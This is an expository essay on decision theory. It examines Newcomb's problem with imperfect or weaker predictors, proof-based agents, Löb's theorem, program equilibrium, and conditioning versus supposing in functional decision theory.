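Whether an agent breaks the rules by lowering the predictor's accuracy to 10 percent depends on what the problem means by 90 percent accuracy. If it means that the predictor would be right nine times in ten about any agent in any of the ten situations, it rules out the program that calls S("typical"), which doesn't guarantee this. But if 90 percent is her record so far, as it would be for any predictor people actually tested, the problem allows both the program and the agent's exploitation of it.

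### A map whose subject can read it

*Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (Wentworth, 2019) discusses a similar problem with maps. A map leaves out most of what it represents and is reliable only for some questions. A street map can show how far apart two places are, but not where the potholes are. In Wentworth's harder case, something in the territory sees the map's predictions and makes them false. An official could watch an online traffic map of New York and close whichever roads it shows as clear. Drivers can also make the map wrong unintentionally, by all taking the recommended route and filling it with traffic.

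The call to S("typical") reliably predicts the agent's behaviour in one situation in ten. It seemed reliable for nine because past agents happened to treat those nine alike. An agent that knows which situation the predictor simulates can behave differently in the others, like the official who closes the clear roads.

Wentworth suggests that the traffic map's makers could respond by randomising their recommendations. Randomising also helps the predictor. Suppose she draws one of the ten situations at random, without knowing which one the agent will face, and calls S on it. If the agent one-boxes only in "typical", she now predicts "one box" only one time in ten, and the agent's average return drops from 1,000,900 to 100,900. One-boxing in all ten situations returns 1,000,000 and is again the best policy. Her predictions are then always correct, although she simulates the wrong situation nine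 times in ten.

She doesn't need to sample every situation as often as it arises. Let w be the chance that the agent faces situation x, and c the chance that she simulates x. By two-boxing there, S gains wK on average, because it picks up the 1,000 dollars whenever x arises. It loses cM, because the opaque box is empty whenever she simulated x. One-boxing in x is therefore better when

c > w × K/M = 0.001w.

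With ten equally likely situations, a chance above one in 10,000 is enough.

The same formula applies when the predictor always simulates the same situation but the agent doesn't know which one. Then c is the prior weight of the world programs in which she simulates x. To two-box in the cold room, the agent would have to be at least 99.99 percent sure that she doesn't simulate a cold room. The policy worth 1,000,900 dollars gains only 900 dollars over simple one-boxing, and an agent that is wrong about which situation she simulates can lose almost the whole million.

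### When the agent cannot tell the inputs apart

If the agent can't feel the cold or see the scratch, its input is "typical" in all ten situations. The prediction line and the choice line then call S on the same input, so the dependence is complete again and S should one-box. Details missing from the summary weaken the dependence only if S receives them.

The case is different if the agent receives the detail but has always ignored it, because another S could use the detail, and updateless reasoning compares all available policies. This is possible even though both calls run the same code. In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, Wentworth argues that when two instances of one program are running, treating only one as an agent gives an invalid model, because the details of the two calculations are correlated. He also doubts that this matters, since the outcome depends only on what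 each instance returns for its input. His doubt seems justified here, because the shared code can check whether the input is "typical" and return different answers accordingly.

The detail also affects the argument that a causal decision theorist should one-box because it might be the simulation. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes this argument too. An agent that notices the cold knows it is not the simulation, because the predictor never simulates a cold room, so it doesn't have this reason to one-box.

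The agent has a stronger reason than usual to one-box on "typical", because the predictor always runs one simulation on that input, while the real agent receives it only one time in ten. With thirding, the agent's credence in being the simulation is 1/1.1, or 10/11. One-boxing then has an expected advantage of 10/11 × 1,000,000 − 1/11 × 1,000 = 909,000 dollars. Multiplied by 1.1, the expected number of agents that receive "typical", this is 999,900 dollars, which is exactly how much one-boxing on "typical" adds to the average return. So a causal decision theorist who reasons this way chooses the same policy as an updateless agent, one-boxing on "typical" and two-boxing on everything else.

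### Refusing in the test and paying in reality

An agent can gain more from telling a test from reality when the predictor is a blackmailer. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has the source code of a wealthy artificial agent. She has written a virus that will cost the agent at least 150 million dollars unless it pays her 100 million, and she will release the virus only if she is quite sure that the agent would pay. They recommend a policy of refusing. They write that an agent with this policy acts as if it couldn't tell whether it really sees the virus or is only the blackmailer's prediction.

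Suppose now that the agent can tell the test from a real attack, because the researcher tests S on a one-line description that leaves out details a real attack would include. Suppose also that she misreads the result one time in ten, and that the virus costs exactly 150 million. An agent that refuses in both cases is attacked one time in ten and loses 15 million on average. An agent that refuses in the test but pays in a real attack is also attacked one time in ten, but loses 100 million each time, or 10 million on average. An agent that pays in both cases is attacked nine times in ten and loses 90 million on average.

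If the researcher runs her test on the short description, the agent saves 5 million by distinguishing the test from reality. If she runs S on the full details instead, she finds that the agent would pay, and its average loss rises to 90 million. Let u be the chance that she uses the full details. Paying only in reality is better than always refusing when 10(1 − u) + 90u < 15, so u must be below 6.25 percent. In Newcomb's problem the corresponding limit was far lower, because the clear box holds so little compared with the opaque one.

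### Stopping the agent after T steps

With a step limit, the predictor can give S its full input, but S may not finish. If S outputs "one box" on x within T steps, the prediction is "one box". If S takes longer, the predictor uses the default prediction, whatever S would eventually output. The agent's return therefore depends on its running time as well as its output.

| Output and running time | Default "two boxes" | Default "one box" |
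|---|---|---|
| "One box" within T steps | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| "One box" after T steps | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| "Two boxes" within T steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "Two boxes" after T steps | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

If the default is "two boxes", the agent should one-box quickly. If the default is "one box", it should wait until the simulation has stopped and then take both boxes. A predictor who wants to avoid this would default to "two boxes", which makes her wrong about slow one-boxers but right about anyone who stalls in order to two-box.

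This method can also produce a 90 percent hit rate. Suppose an agent always one-boxes but finishes within T steps on only nine inputs out of ten. If the predictor defaults to "two boxes" on the rest, the agent averages 900,000 dollars, the same as with symmetric flips. But here the agent can prevent the errors. If it speeds up on the slow inputs, it earns 1,000,000 dollars and the predictor is always right. If it can't speed up, it should two-box on those inputs, which raises its average to 900,100 dollars. The predictor is then always right too, because the default is correct for the slow inputs.

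An agent that chooses by proof, like Slepnev's, can find it hard to decide quickly. To learn that one-boxing pays a million here, it needs a proof about the world program that includes the number T. If the digits of T follow no pattern, writing it down takes about log₂ T bits, and there are about T strings of that length. The whole proof is longer, so an exhaustive search for it takes more than T steps. The predictor therefore stops the simulation before the agent finds the proof, and leaves the box empty.

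This obstacle comes from the digits of T, not its size. The number 10^(10^10) has about ten billion digits but takes only a few characters to define. If the proof were a million bits long, a search through all strings up to that length would check roughly 10^301,030 strings, which is tiny compared with T. An agent that can also prove a bound on its own running time can then finish early enough and prove that it will.

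Problems that the programmer foresees have a simpler remedy. Dai asks what S should be, and S can begin with a line that recognises Newcomb's problem and immediately returns "one box". An agent that must work out its answer to an unfamiliar problem has no such line, so it has to weigh the value of further thought against the chance that the predictor will stop the simulation before it answers.

The predictor could avoid a default by reading the answer S favours at step T. But the agent could then favour one-boxing until step T and change its mind afterwards. If it knows T and can count its own steps, it knows at step T + 1 that it is not the simulation, just as an agent in the cold room does. It can then take both boxes and leave with 1,001,000 dollars. Under the default "two boxes", the same delay would leave it with 1,000 dollars. An agent with many more than T steps could run the predictor's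 entire calculation before choosing.

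## What if the agent can work out the prediction itself?

In *Example decision theory problem* (2011), Slepnev posted a puzzle that Gary Drescher had proposed the year before under the name "agent simulates predictor". Drescher credits Dai and others with earlier Prisoner's Dilemmas with the same difficulty. Drescher's puzzle uses the boxes from Newcomb's problem. The predictor can do far too little reasoning to run the agent, but she knows in outline how its program works. The agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole program before it chooses.

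The agent that can work out the prediction itself gets 1,000 dollars, while an agent whose entire code is "return one box" gets 1,000,000. The extra power leaves the agent worse off, although one would expect it to help or at least do no harm.

### How the proof search goes wrong

Slepnev's agent chooses by proof, as his earlier one did, and searches all proofs up to some length M. The predictor also searches for proofs, but only up to a much smaller length N. If she proves which output S will give, she fills the opaque box or leaves it empty accordingly. Her proof system has one axiom that the agent's lacks, namely that the agent's system is consistent. A commenter noted that the problem doesn't specify what she does if she finds no proof. Suppose she then leaves the box empty.

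1. The predictor's search is a finite calculation, and M is large enough for a proof that writes it out line by line. So the agent finds a proof that the opaque box holds X, where X is either 0 or 1,000,000.
2. A few more lines prove that "one box" returns X and that "two boxes" returns X + 1,000.
3. To take one box, the agent would also need a proof that "one box" returns some Y greater than X + 1,000.
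4. Suppose it found one and took one box. Its system could prove that too, by writing out the agent's run, and so could prove that the program returned both X and Y. That is a contradiction.
5. If the agent's system is consistent, then, the agent takes both boxes.

The predictor can follow these steps without knowing X or running the agent. The argument is short enough to fit within N, and her extra axiom supplies the consistency that step 5 needs. She leaves the box empty, and the agent works out that X = 0 and takes both boxes.

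All of the proofs are correct. "If S returns 'one box', the program returns 0" is true because S doesn't return "one box". "If S returns 'one box', the program returns 1,000,000" is true for the same reason, but the agent's system proves only the first statement. That statement is misleading, because if S had been a simple program that returns "one box", the predictor would have proved that it does and filled the box.

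The predictor is right 100 percent of the time here. The agent still reasons as it would about a predictor who ignores it, because the contents of the box are already a constant by the time it compares its options. Working out the prediction gave the agent the same result as if it had discarded a world program after an observation.

### Why an exact call hides the problem

If the prediction line is S(x), the agent cannot calculate the prediction first, because it would have to run S, which would begin by calculating the prediction, and so on without end. It also cannot find a proof that writes out its own run, because that run checks every proof up to length M, so a full record of it is longer than M. The only useful proofs it can find treat the output of S as unknown and trace its effect through both lines of the program.

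The agent sees that the prediction depends on its output partly because it can't find out what the prediction is. Adding a random flip after the exact call doesn't change this. But if the predictor takes little compute to run, the agent can work out the prediction and may then fail to see the dependence, even if the predictor is always right.

### More time or stronger axioms

A version from 2015 separates computing time from the strength of the axioms. It uses provability logic, a modal logic in which □p means that p is provable. One side reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and the other reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that everything PA proves is true.

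A lemma links the two theories. If ZFC has a short proof that a program with two possible outputs halts within N steps, then ZFC also has a short proof that the program returns "one box" exactly when PA proves that it does. The lemma holds because writing out the run gives a PA proof of the output, and ZFC proves that PA proves only truths.

The agent looks for a proof that some action returns 1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

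| Predictor | Agent | Opaque box | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA, no length limit | ZFC, proofs up to N | full | 1,000,000 |
| ZFC, proofs up to N | PA, no length limit | empty | 1,000 |

In the first row, the box is full exactly when PA proves that the agent one-boxes. By the lemma, ZFC can prove that PA proves this exactly when the agent does one-box. The agent therefore proves that "one box" returns 1,000,000. It can't prove that anything returns 1,001,000, so it takes one box.

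In the second row, the lemma applies to the predictor. If she fills the box, PA proves this by writing out her run, so it also proves that two-boxing returns 1,001,000. If she leaves it empty, PA proves that two-boxing returns 1,000 and proves no higher return for either action. The agent therefore two-boxes in both cases. This fact has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gets the same results with a system that adds to PA every true statement of the form "for all n, φ(n)", where φ is checkable by a bounded search. Having these axioms is like having an oracle that decides whether any given program halts.

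The losing agent can prove that "one box" returns 0, but not that it returns 1,000,000. It also can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so it has no guarantee that the predictor reasons correctly. An agent in that position is arguably right to take both boxes.

A commenter on *Example decision theory problem* thought the predictor's extra axiom was unfair, and pointed out that without it the predictor could prove nothing about the agent. But removing the axiom helps the agent only if the predictor fills the box by default. The agent then works out that the box is full and takes both boxes, getting 1,001,000. If the predictor leaves the box empty by default, the agent still gets 1,000.

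### A game that the better predictor loses

Soares and Fallenstein describe another of Slepnev's examples, in which the player with less foresight earns more. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything.

The human doesn't understand the agent's algorithm but remembers that it predicts people very well, so they write 9. The agent foresees this, and its best reply is 1, so it gets 1 dollar and the human gets 9. If the agent had been unable to foresee anything and had simply written 5, a human who knew this would have written 5 too.

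However, an agent that refuses to adapt loses money against players who don't respond to its policy. Suppose that a share c of human players work out the agent's policy and give the best reply to it, while the others write 9 regardless. An agent that always gives the best reply gets 1 dollar from each player. An agent that always writes 5 gets 5 dollars from each player in the first group and nothing from the second, an average of 5c dollars. It does better than the adapting agent only if more than a fifth of the players respond to its policy.

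### Calculating the prediction is like seeing the box

An agent that works out the prediction before choosing is in much the same position as one that can see into a transparent box. It has four policies, because it can make either of two choices for each of the two predictions. We assume that the predictor correctly foresees the two policies under which the agent makes the same choice whatever it calculates.

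| If it works out "one box" | If it works out "two boxes" | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | 1,000,000 |
| two boxes | two boxes | 1,000 |
| one box | two boxes | 1,000 + 999,000x |
| two boxes | one box | 1,001,000y |

Here x and y are the chances that she predicts "one box" for the third and fourth policies. The problem doesn't fix either number. Either prediction would be true under the third policy and false under the fourth, so accuracy doesn't decide between them. No policy beats always one-boxing unless y is above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

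Slepnev's agent never compares the policies in the table, because by the time it has a proof about each action, it knows which column it is in. Slepnev wrote that Dai had a tentative theory that solved the problem, but did not describe it. Several other remedies try to make the agent compare the policies, or do something equivalent, before it knows its column.

### Choosing a policy early

Policy selection is Abram Demski's name for an approach in which the agent spends a small, fixed number of steps choosing a policy and the rest of its time carrying it out. The policy can still include further calculation and acting on the result. The term also refers to choosing among whole policies in general, but what matters here is that the agent chooses early.

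In Slepnev's problem, the agent would choose before it could finish running the predictor, when it had only a rough probability that the box is full under each policy. That is enough with Newcomb's payoffs, because one-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the agent thinks it makes a full box more than 0.1 percentage points more likely. Afterwards, the agent can run the predictor, learn that the box is full, and still leave the 1,000 dollars. One commenter on *Example decision theory problem* suggested instead that the agent should one-box while fully expecting an empty box, but an agent that chooses early doesn't need this false expectation.

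It is hard to decide how early the agent should choose. If it waits too long, it will have already worked out the prediction, but if it chooses too soon, its probabilities may be worthless. Logical induction, a leading theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, gives almost no guarantees about the quality of beliefs after a short time. A fixed number of steps also won't suit every predictor, because some finish sooner than others.

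An agent loses nothing by choosing early if it can foresee which calculation will matter, since its policy can be to finish that calculation first. It can do this reliably only if its early beliefs at least reflect how poor they are. But an agent that learns to distrust its early beliefs will often postpone its choice, which can cost it $999,000 in Slepnev's problem.

Another problem arises when two agents both use this method, and it is one reason Demski later doubted the method. Each agent wants to settle its policy first, so that the other has to adapt. In the number-writing game, two agents that both rush to commit to 9 get nothing. The choice is also harder, because instead of choosing among 11 numbers, the agent must choose among 11¹¹, or about 285 billion, ways of assigning a reply to each number the opponent might write, and it has less time to do so. It still seems sensible to Demski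 to ignore what one has observed, but not what one has calculated, although he is uncomfortable drawing so sharp a line between the two.

### Short proofs that refer to themselves

Instead of running the predictor, the agent could also search for a short proof about her. Suppose it searches only for a proof of the statement q: "if S returns 'one box', the program returns 1,000,000." It takes one box if it finds a proof and both boxes otherwise. The predictor fills the box if she finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. People usually guess at first that both searches fail because each depends on the other succeeding.

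By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if p is provable, then p is true" can also prove p. Suppose that q has a short proof. The agent finds it and one-boxes. Without running the agent's search, the predictor can prove that the agent one-boxes by writing down the proof of q and citing the line of code that makes the agent act on it. She therefore fills the box, so one-boxing returns 1,000,000 and q is true.

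This reasoning shows that if q has a short proof, q is true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that q does have a proof, provided both search limits are large enough. The agent one-boxes and the box is full, although neither side ran the other.

The method works because the agent tries to prove one statement and stops when it succeeds. If it went on to look for the best possible return from two-boxing, it would face the old difficulty again. Stopping early can also be a mistake. Against a predictor who always fills the box, q is easy to prove, so the agent takes one box and needlessly gives up 1,000 dollars.

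Ideally the agent would discover for itself when to stop thinking. A commenter asked Slepnev what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than N leads to only 1,000 dollars. A learning agent could reach a similar conclusion from experience, if it can consider the hypothesis "if I run no expensive programs and take one box, the predictor will expect one box". Vanessa Kosoy proposed something like this in an exchange with Demski. The agent must then treat thinking as an act with its own effects, which gives it many more hypotheses to consider.

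### Is the problem fair?

Another response is that the agent has done nothing wrong. A commenter on *Example decision theory problem* distinguished a strategy, meaning a policy, from a decision theory, which produces a strategy when given a world and a set of preferences. On this view, a predictor is allowed to examine an agent's strategy but not the theory that produced it, and Slepnev's problem is ill-posed because its predictor examines the theory.

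A predictor that searches only for short proofs can unfairly treat two agents differently when they make the same choice. Suppose one agent returns "one box" immediately, and another returns it after a long search whose result no short proof can establish. The predictor fills the box for the first agent but leaves it empty for the second, because it finds no proof of what the second will do. The first agent gets 1,000,000 dollars and the second gets nothing. A problem that pays agents for considering their options in alphabetical order would be unfair in the same way.

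The complaint is much weaker if the problem repeats. Suppose the predictor ignores the agent's code and predicts from its choices in earlier rounds. In the simplest case, she expects the agent to repeat its last choice. One-boxing now then costs the agent 1,000 dollars but makes the box full next round. If the agent values a dollar in the next round at δ dollars now, it should one-box when δ × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000, which means when δ is above 0.001.

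Kosoy and Demski disagreed about an agent that cares less about the future than this. Kosoy thought it should two-box, since by its own values the first round matters most and nothing it does then can change a prediction already made. Demski replied that impatience isn't the real issue, because if both sides could study each other's code before the first round, an agent that predictably one-boxes would do better even in that round. He also argued that a predictor who foresees two-boxing in the last round will leave the box empty in that round, which removes the agent's reason to one-box in the round before, and so on back to the start. Over ten rounds, an agent that two-boxes every time gets 10,000 dollars and a predictable one-boxer gets 10,000,000.

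Kosoy objected that one can't assume both that the agent is far more powerful than the predictor and that the predictor is right in the first round, because such an agent could work out the prediction and contradict it. Demski answered that the agent could do this but has no reason to. The table of policies supports his answer for Newcomb's problem. The charge of unfairness is correct for a single round, but it is of little use to someone writing S, who can choose how long S runs as well as what it returns.

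### Agents that do the opposite

Kosoy's objection rests on an old argument called diagonalisation. An agent can run the predictor's program on its own code and then do the opposite of what the program predicts. It takes both boxes if the prediction is "one box", and one box if the prediction is "two boxes", so the prediction is wrong whatever program the predictor uses. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the predictor, so no predictor is exact for every agent that can outcompute it.

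The predictor can avoid this problem if she has more time than the agent, because she can then run it to see what it does. She can also use a private coin, whose outcome the agent can't foresee. But if the agent knows how the coin is weighted, it can choose whichever action she is less likely to predict, and she will be right at most half the time.

A contrary agent does badly in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor leaves the box empty whenever she can't make a correct prediction, the agent works out that the box is empty and takes only that box. In Death in Damascus, though, being contrary is ideal, because an agent that can work out which city Death will visit goes to the other one and lives. So how well we can expect a weaker predictor to do depends on whether the agent gains by being predictable.

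### Errors that bring mutual simulation to an end

If the predictor runs the agent and the agent runs the predictor, neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's "robust program equilibrium" uses random error to stop the regress. Each program has a small chance ε of returning a fixed answer without running the other. Written for Newcomb's problem with ε = 0.1, the idea looks like this:

```
def predictor(x):
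    if chance(0.1):
        return "one box"
    return S(x)

def S(x):
    if chance(0.1):
        return "one box"
    return predictor(x)
```

Each call ends the chain with probability 0.1, so a chain lasts 1/ε = 10 calls on average. Only about three chains in 100,000 last more than a hundred calls. The last call returns "one box" and every earlier call copies that answer, so the prediction and the choice are always "one box", and the agent gets 1,000,000 dollars.

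The world program needs random error to return a result here, whereas in the flip program the error made the predictor less accurate. The error still slightly weakens the prediction's dependence on the agent's choice. An agent that always two-boxes finds a full box one time in ten and averages 101,000 dollars. Errors never affect an agent that always one-boxes, because the fixed answer is "one box".

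Oesterheld designed the method for games in which each player submits a program that can run the opponent's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, his program cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program against its own code and copies the resulting move. With the payoffs in Soares and Fallenstein's version, an opponent that always cooperates against this program gets 2, while one that always defects gets 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε on average, so cooperating is better for any ε below one half. Two such programs cooperate every time, and they don't need to recognise each other's code or prove anything about it.

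The agent still has a definite expected payoff even if S is a program that runs predictor(x) and returns the opposite. Let f be the probability that the predictor returns "one box". The predictor returns "one box" automatically one time in ten, and otherwise returns the output of the agent, which one-boxes with probability 1 − f. So f = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − f), which gives f = 1/1.9, or about 0.526. The agent averages roughly 526,800 dollars, and the predictor is right just under 50 percent of the time.

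Each call must draw fresh random bits. If all the calls reused one bit, the chain would either stop at the first call or never stop. The predictor must also have enough computing resources to run the chain, which she doesn't if S runs a vast proof search before calling her. Each call should start at most one other. If every call that isn't skipped starts three more, as it might when a predictor takes a majority vote, the expected number of calls is multiplied by 3(1 − ε) at each level, and the process is certain to end only if ε is at least two thirds.

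## What if the predictor is a separate program that never calls the agent?

A psychologist who predicts choices from a questionnaire runs neither the agent's code nor a simplified version of it. In the world program, her prediction line calls a separate program, Q:

```
def world():
    x = "a clear box with 1,000 and an opaque box"
    prediction = Q(x)
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
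    choice = S(x)
    return opaque if choice == "one box" else opaque + 1000
```

S appears only in the choice line. If the agent replaces that one call with a constant and leaves Q unchanged, two-boxing returns 1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever Q outputs. Any reason to one-box has to come from what the agent knows about how Q's output relates to its own.

### When the two programs provably agree

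In the easiest case, that of agent1(), agent2() and agent3() from the discussion of Slepnev's post, a proof that the functions are equivalent has the same effect as an exact call. If the agent has a proof that Q(x) = S(x), it can write S(x) in the prediction line and treat the predictor as perfect. The proof only has to cover the input x, so Q may differ from S on every other input.

Two programs can also agree without the agent being able to prove it. They might compute the same function in such different ways that the agent can't find a proof within its search limit. The agent may then have good reason to think that the outputs match, but no guarantee, just as when Q really is fallible.

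### Dai's unspecified prediction function

*Towards a New Decision Theory* gives a rule for such cases. In Counterfactual Mugging, the agent, S, has to examine Omega's unspecified prediction function, Omega_Predict, and try to work out how accurate it is. S should pay if, according to its "mathematical intuition", Omega_Predict is sufficiently more likely to return "give" if S outputs "give" on heads.

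The rule still applies when Omega_Predict doesn't contain S. It covers exact copies, noisy copies and unrelated code, because the agent only needs to judge how the prediction varies with its own output. The agent can ignore any program that never calls it on the present input and is logically independent of what it returns. Such a program adds the same amount to the value of every output, so the agent doesn't need to change the program's weight.

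All the difficulty is now in the intuition, which Dai leaves as an open problem. Dai calls even the use of expected utility under logical uncertainty a placeholder.

### Credences about two fixed outputs

Suppose the agent has read the code of S and Q but has run neither. Each program returns one definite answer on x, and the agent doesn't know which. It might have these credences:

| | Q returns "one box" | Q returns "two boxes" |
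|---|---|---|
| S returns "one box" | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| S returns "two boxes" | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The agent thinks a match is 90 percent likely. Each row adds up to 0.5, so the chance of a full box is a = 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 given that S one-boxes, and b = 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 given that it two-boxes. The expected value is therefore 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing, the same as in the noise model. The difference a − b is 0.8, far above the 0.001 beyond which one-boxing has the higher expected value.

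But nothing in this program is random. Running S and Q would show whether the prediction was right, and the 90 percent describes only the agent's ignorance of the result. In the noise model, a and b follow from an error rate that the programmer has fixed, whereas here they follow from the agent's beliefs about S and Q and can change when those beliefs do. Suppose the agent comes to think that both programs probably one-box, and its credences become 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. It still assigns a 90 percent probability to a match, but a is now 0.944, b is 0.5 and the gap is 0.444.

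### How the agent can lose the connection

If the agent runs Q and gets "one box", only the left column of the table still applies. The agent then finds that two-boxing is worth 1,000 more, as does Slepnev's agent that works out the prediction before choosing.

A partial calculation is much less harmful. Suppose the agent traces some of Q's code and finds evidence that is L times as likely if Q returns "one box" as if it returns "two boxes". Starting from the symmetric table, the gap becomes

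9/(L + 9) − 1/(9L + 1).

With L = 1 this is 0.8. It falls below 0.001 only when L reaches about 8,880, at which point the agent is 99.99 percent sure of the prediction. So an agent that has a good idea of what Q will return, but is not almost certain, should still one-box.

The agent can also lose the connection between S and Q without learning much about Q itself. Suppose one programmer wrote both programs. She has a habit of writing either one-boxing or two-boxing programs, and the agent thinks the two habits equally likely. Each program follows her habit with probability 0.947, independently of the other. The programs therefore agree with probability 0.947² + 0.053², or about 0.9, which reproduces the symmetric table. If the agent learns that her habit was one-boxing, the chance of a full box rises to 0.947 whichever output S gives, because the habit already accounts for the resemblance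 between the programs. One-boxing is then worth about 947,000 and two-boxing about 948,000.

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory with an argument of this kind, called the "tickle defence". An agent that can feel the inclination behind its choice has already learned from the inclination whatever the choice would have revealed. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent following this version of the theory takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Learning about the programmer would make no such difference in the flip program, because its prediction line calls S.

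### Conditioning and supposing

So far the agent has *conditioned* on its output. It has taken the cases in which S returns "two boxes" and asked how often Q returns "one box" among them. It could instead *suppose* that S returns "two boxes", which means changing that output and whatever depends on it, and leaving everything else as it was. The two methods agree for an exact call, with or without flips. They can disagree for a separate program, and the table of credences isn't enough to determine what to suppose, because it doesn't show why the outputs tend to match.

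Suppose they match because S and Q share a subroutine, R, which forms a quick first impression of the problem:

```
def Q(x):
    return R(x)

def S(x):
    impression = R(x)
    return deliberate(x, impression)
```

The agent thinks R is equally likely to return either answer, and that deliberate() has a 90 percent chance of matching R's answer. The agent can't inspect the impression before it chooses. These beliefs produce the symmetric table again. But R doesn't depend on what deliberate() returns, so the chance of a full box stays at one half whichever output the agent supposes.

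| Method | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the output of S | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| Supposing a different output, with R unchanged | 500,000 | 501,000 |

If Q instead contained its own imperfect version of deliberate(), supposing could also give 900,000 against 101,000. The same credences then lead to opposite advice, depending on which part of the agent's code the predictor shares.

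Another weakness of conditioning is that its results depend on what the agent expects itself to do. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take 1 dollar or 100 dollars. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it chose, in which case it will need a medical check-up costing 1,000 dollars. If the agent is nearly certain that it will take the 1 dollar, then taking the 100 is strong evidence of a cosmic ray, and conditioning values that action at −900 dollars. So the agent takes the 1 dollar, as it expected to. An agent that supposes the action instead of conditioning on it doesn't change its estimate of the chance of a cosmic ray, so it takes the 100.

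### Lesions as shared subroutines

The best-known case of this structure is the smoking lesion problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 percent of them cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1 percent get cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth 1,000,000.

This is Newcomb's problem with a 99 percent accurate predictor and different labels. Conditioning gives 990,000 for refraining and 11,000 for smoking. But the lesion is already present or absent, and it doesn't evaluate anybody's reasoning, so under supposition smoking just adds its own value. Functional decision theory therefore recommends smoking, although it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theory also recommends smoking, while evidential decision theory (without the tickle defence)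 recommends refraining.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that philosophers drop the example, for two reasons. The agent must be ignorant of its own desires, since otherwise it would know whether it had the lesion. And if everyone followed evidential decision theory, nobody would smoke and the correlation would disappear.

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, discuss a harder case called Murder Lesion, in which the agent can shoot a tyrant. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake. 80 percent of people with the lesion shoot and always miss, while 10 percent of those without it shoot and always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. Conditional on shooting, the chance of having the lesion is 0.16/0.24 = 2/3, so shooting is worth about −16.7. If the agent instead supposes that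 it shoots, without treating this as evidence about the lesion, the chance stays at 0.2 and shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2.

A deterministic function returns the same output on the same inputs in every agent, so a lesion can't affect the decision by changing what the function returns. *Cheating Death in Damascus* therefore has the lesion influence which hard-wired program the agent carries. With probability y that program acts on impulse, and otherwise it follows functional decision theory. If the theory recommends shooting, the average payoff rises by 2(1 − y). The theory ignores the correlation between the lesion and shooting because that correlation comes entirely from cases in which the agent acts on impulse.

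In a record of past cases, a trait may be linked to people's acts but not to the output of their decision procedure, if the trait works by overriding that procedure. An agent that conditions on the output of S, rather than on what its body does, would then find no gap either. The two methods still differ in the program with R, where the impression enters the deliberation.

### Subjunctive dependence

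Functional decision theory needs a rule for what else to change when it changes the agent's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relevant relation *subjunctive dependence*, which two physical systems have when they compute the same function. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. If that calculator and another one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other, since the Tokyo one would still be pink if the Paris one were green.

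To choose, the agent uses a graph in which arrows show what depends on what. It sets the node for its decision function to "one box" and recalculates everything that depends on that node, then does the same for "two boxes". The prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on that node, but the cancer in the smoking lesion problem doesn't.

The theory takes this graph as given. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for graphs of dependence between computations. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Some of the theory's supporters hope to do without a graph by conditioning, for each possible output, on the mathematical statement that the function returns it. But the function returns only one of the two outputs, so the statement about the other is false,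 and there is no accepted definition of probabilities conditional on a false mathematical statement.

An imperfect Q raises another problem, because Q and S don't strictly compute the same function. Levinstein and Soares think that if the predictor runs a decent approximation of the agent, the two outputs should still vary together, but they have no full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough and rely on examples instead. If Death decides where to wait for the agent by consulting a reliable appointment book, the entry depends on the agent's decision procedure, even though the book doesn't run it. If 99 percent of blue-eyed people take two boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour, her prediction about a blue-eyed agent doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure, so the agent should two-box.

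Both verdicts are plausible, and each depends on whether the entry, or the eye colour, would have been different if the procedure had returned something else. Reliability can't explain why the verdicts differ, since eye colour is also 99 percent reliable here. Readers can answer the question for eye colour because they know roughly where it comes from, but for an unfamiliar program Q, the missing theory was supposed to provide the answer.

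A commenter on LessWrong put a similar worry to Dai. If a world program's prediction line calls S, and we replace that call with a constant equal to what S actually returns, the old and new programs give the same result for the real output but different results for the other possible output. The commenter argued that a modeller who just picks the version with the call has assumed the dependence that the theory was meant to reveal. Dai answered that the agent starts with all possible world programs and uses its inputs to tell which of them it is in. In these thought experiments, we assume it has enough evidence to trust the description.

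Suppose the agent gives weight w to a prediction that depends on its output as in the noise model, at 90 percent accuracy, and the remaining weight to one that doesn't. The gap is then 0.8w, and one-boxing is better when w exceeds 1/800. Two-boxing is justified only if the agent is at least 99.875 percent sure that there is no dependence.

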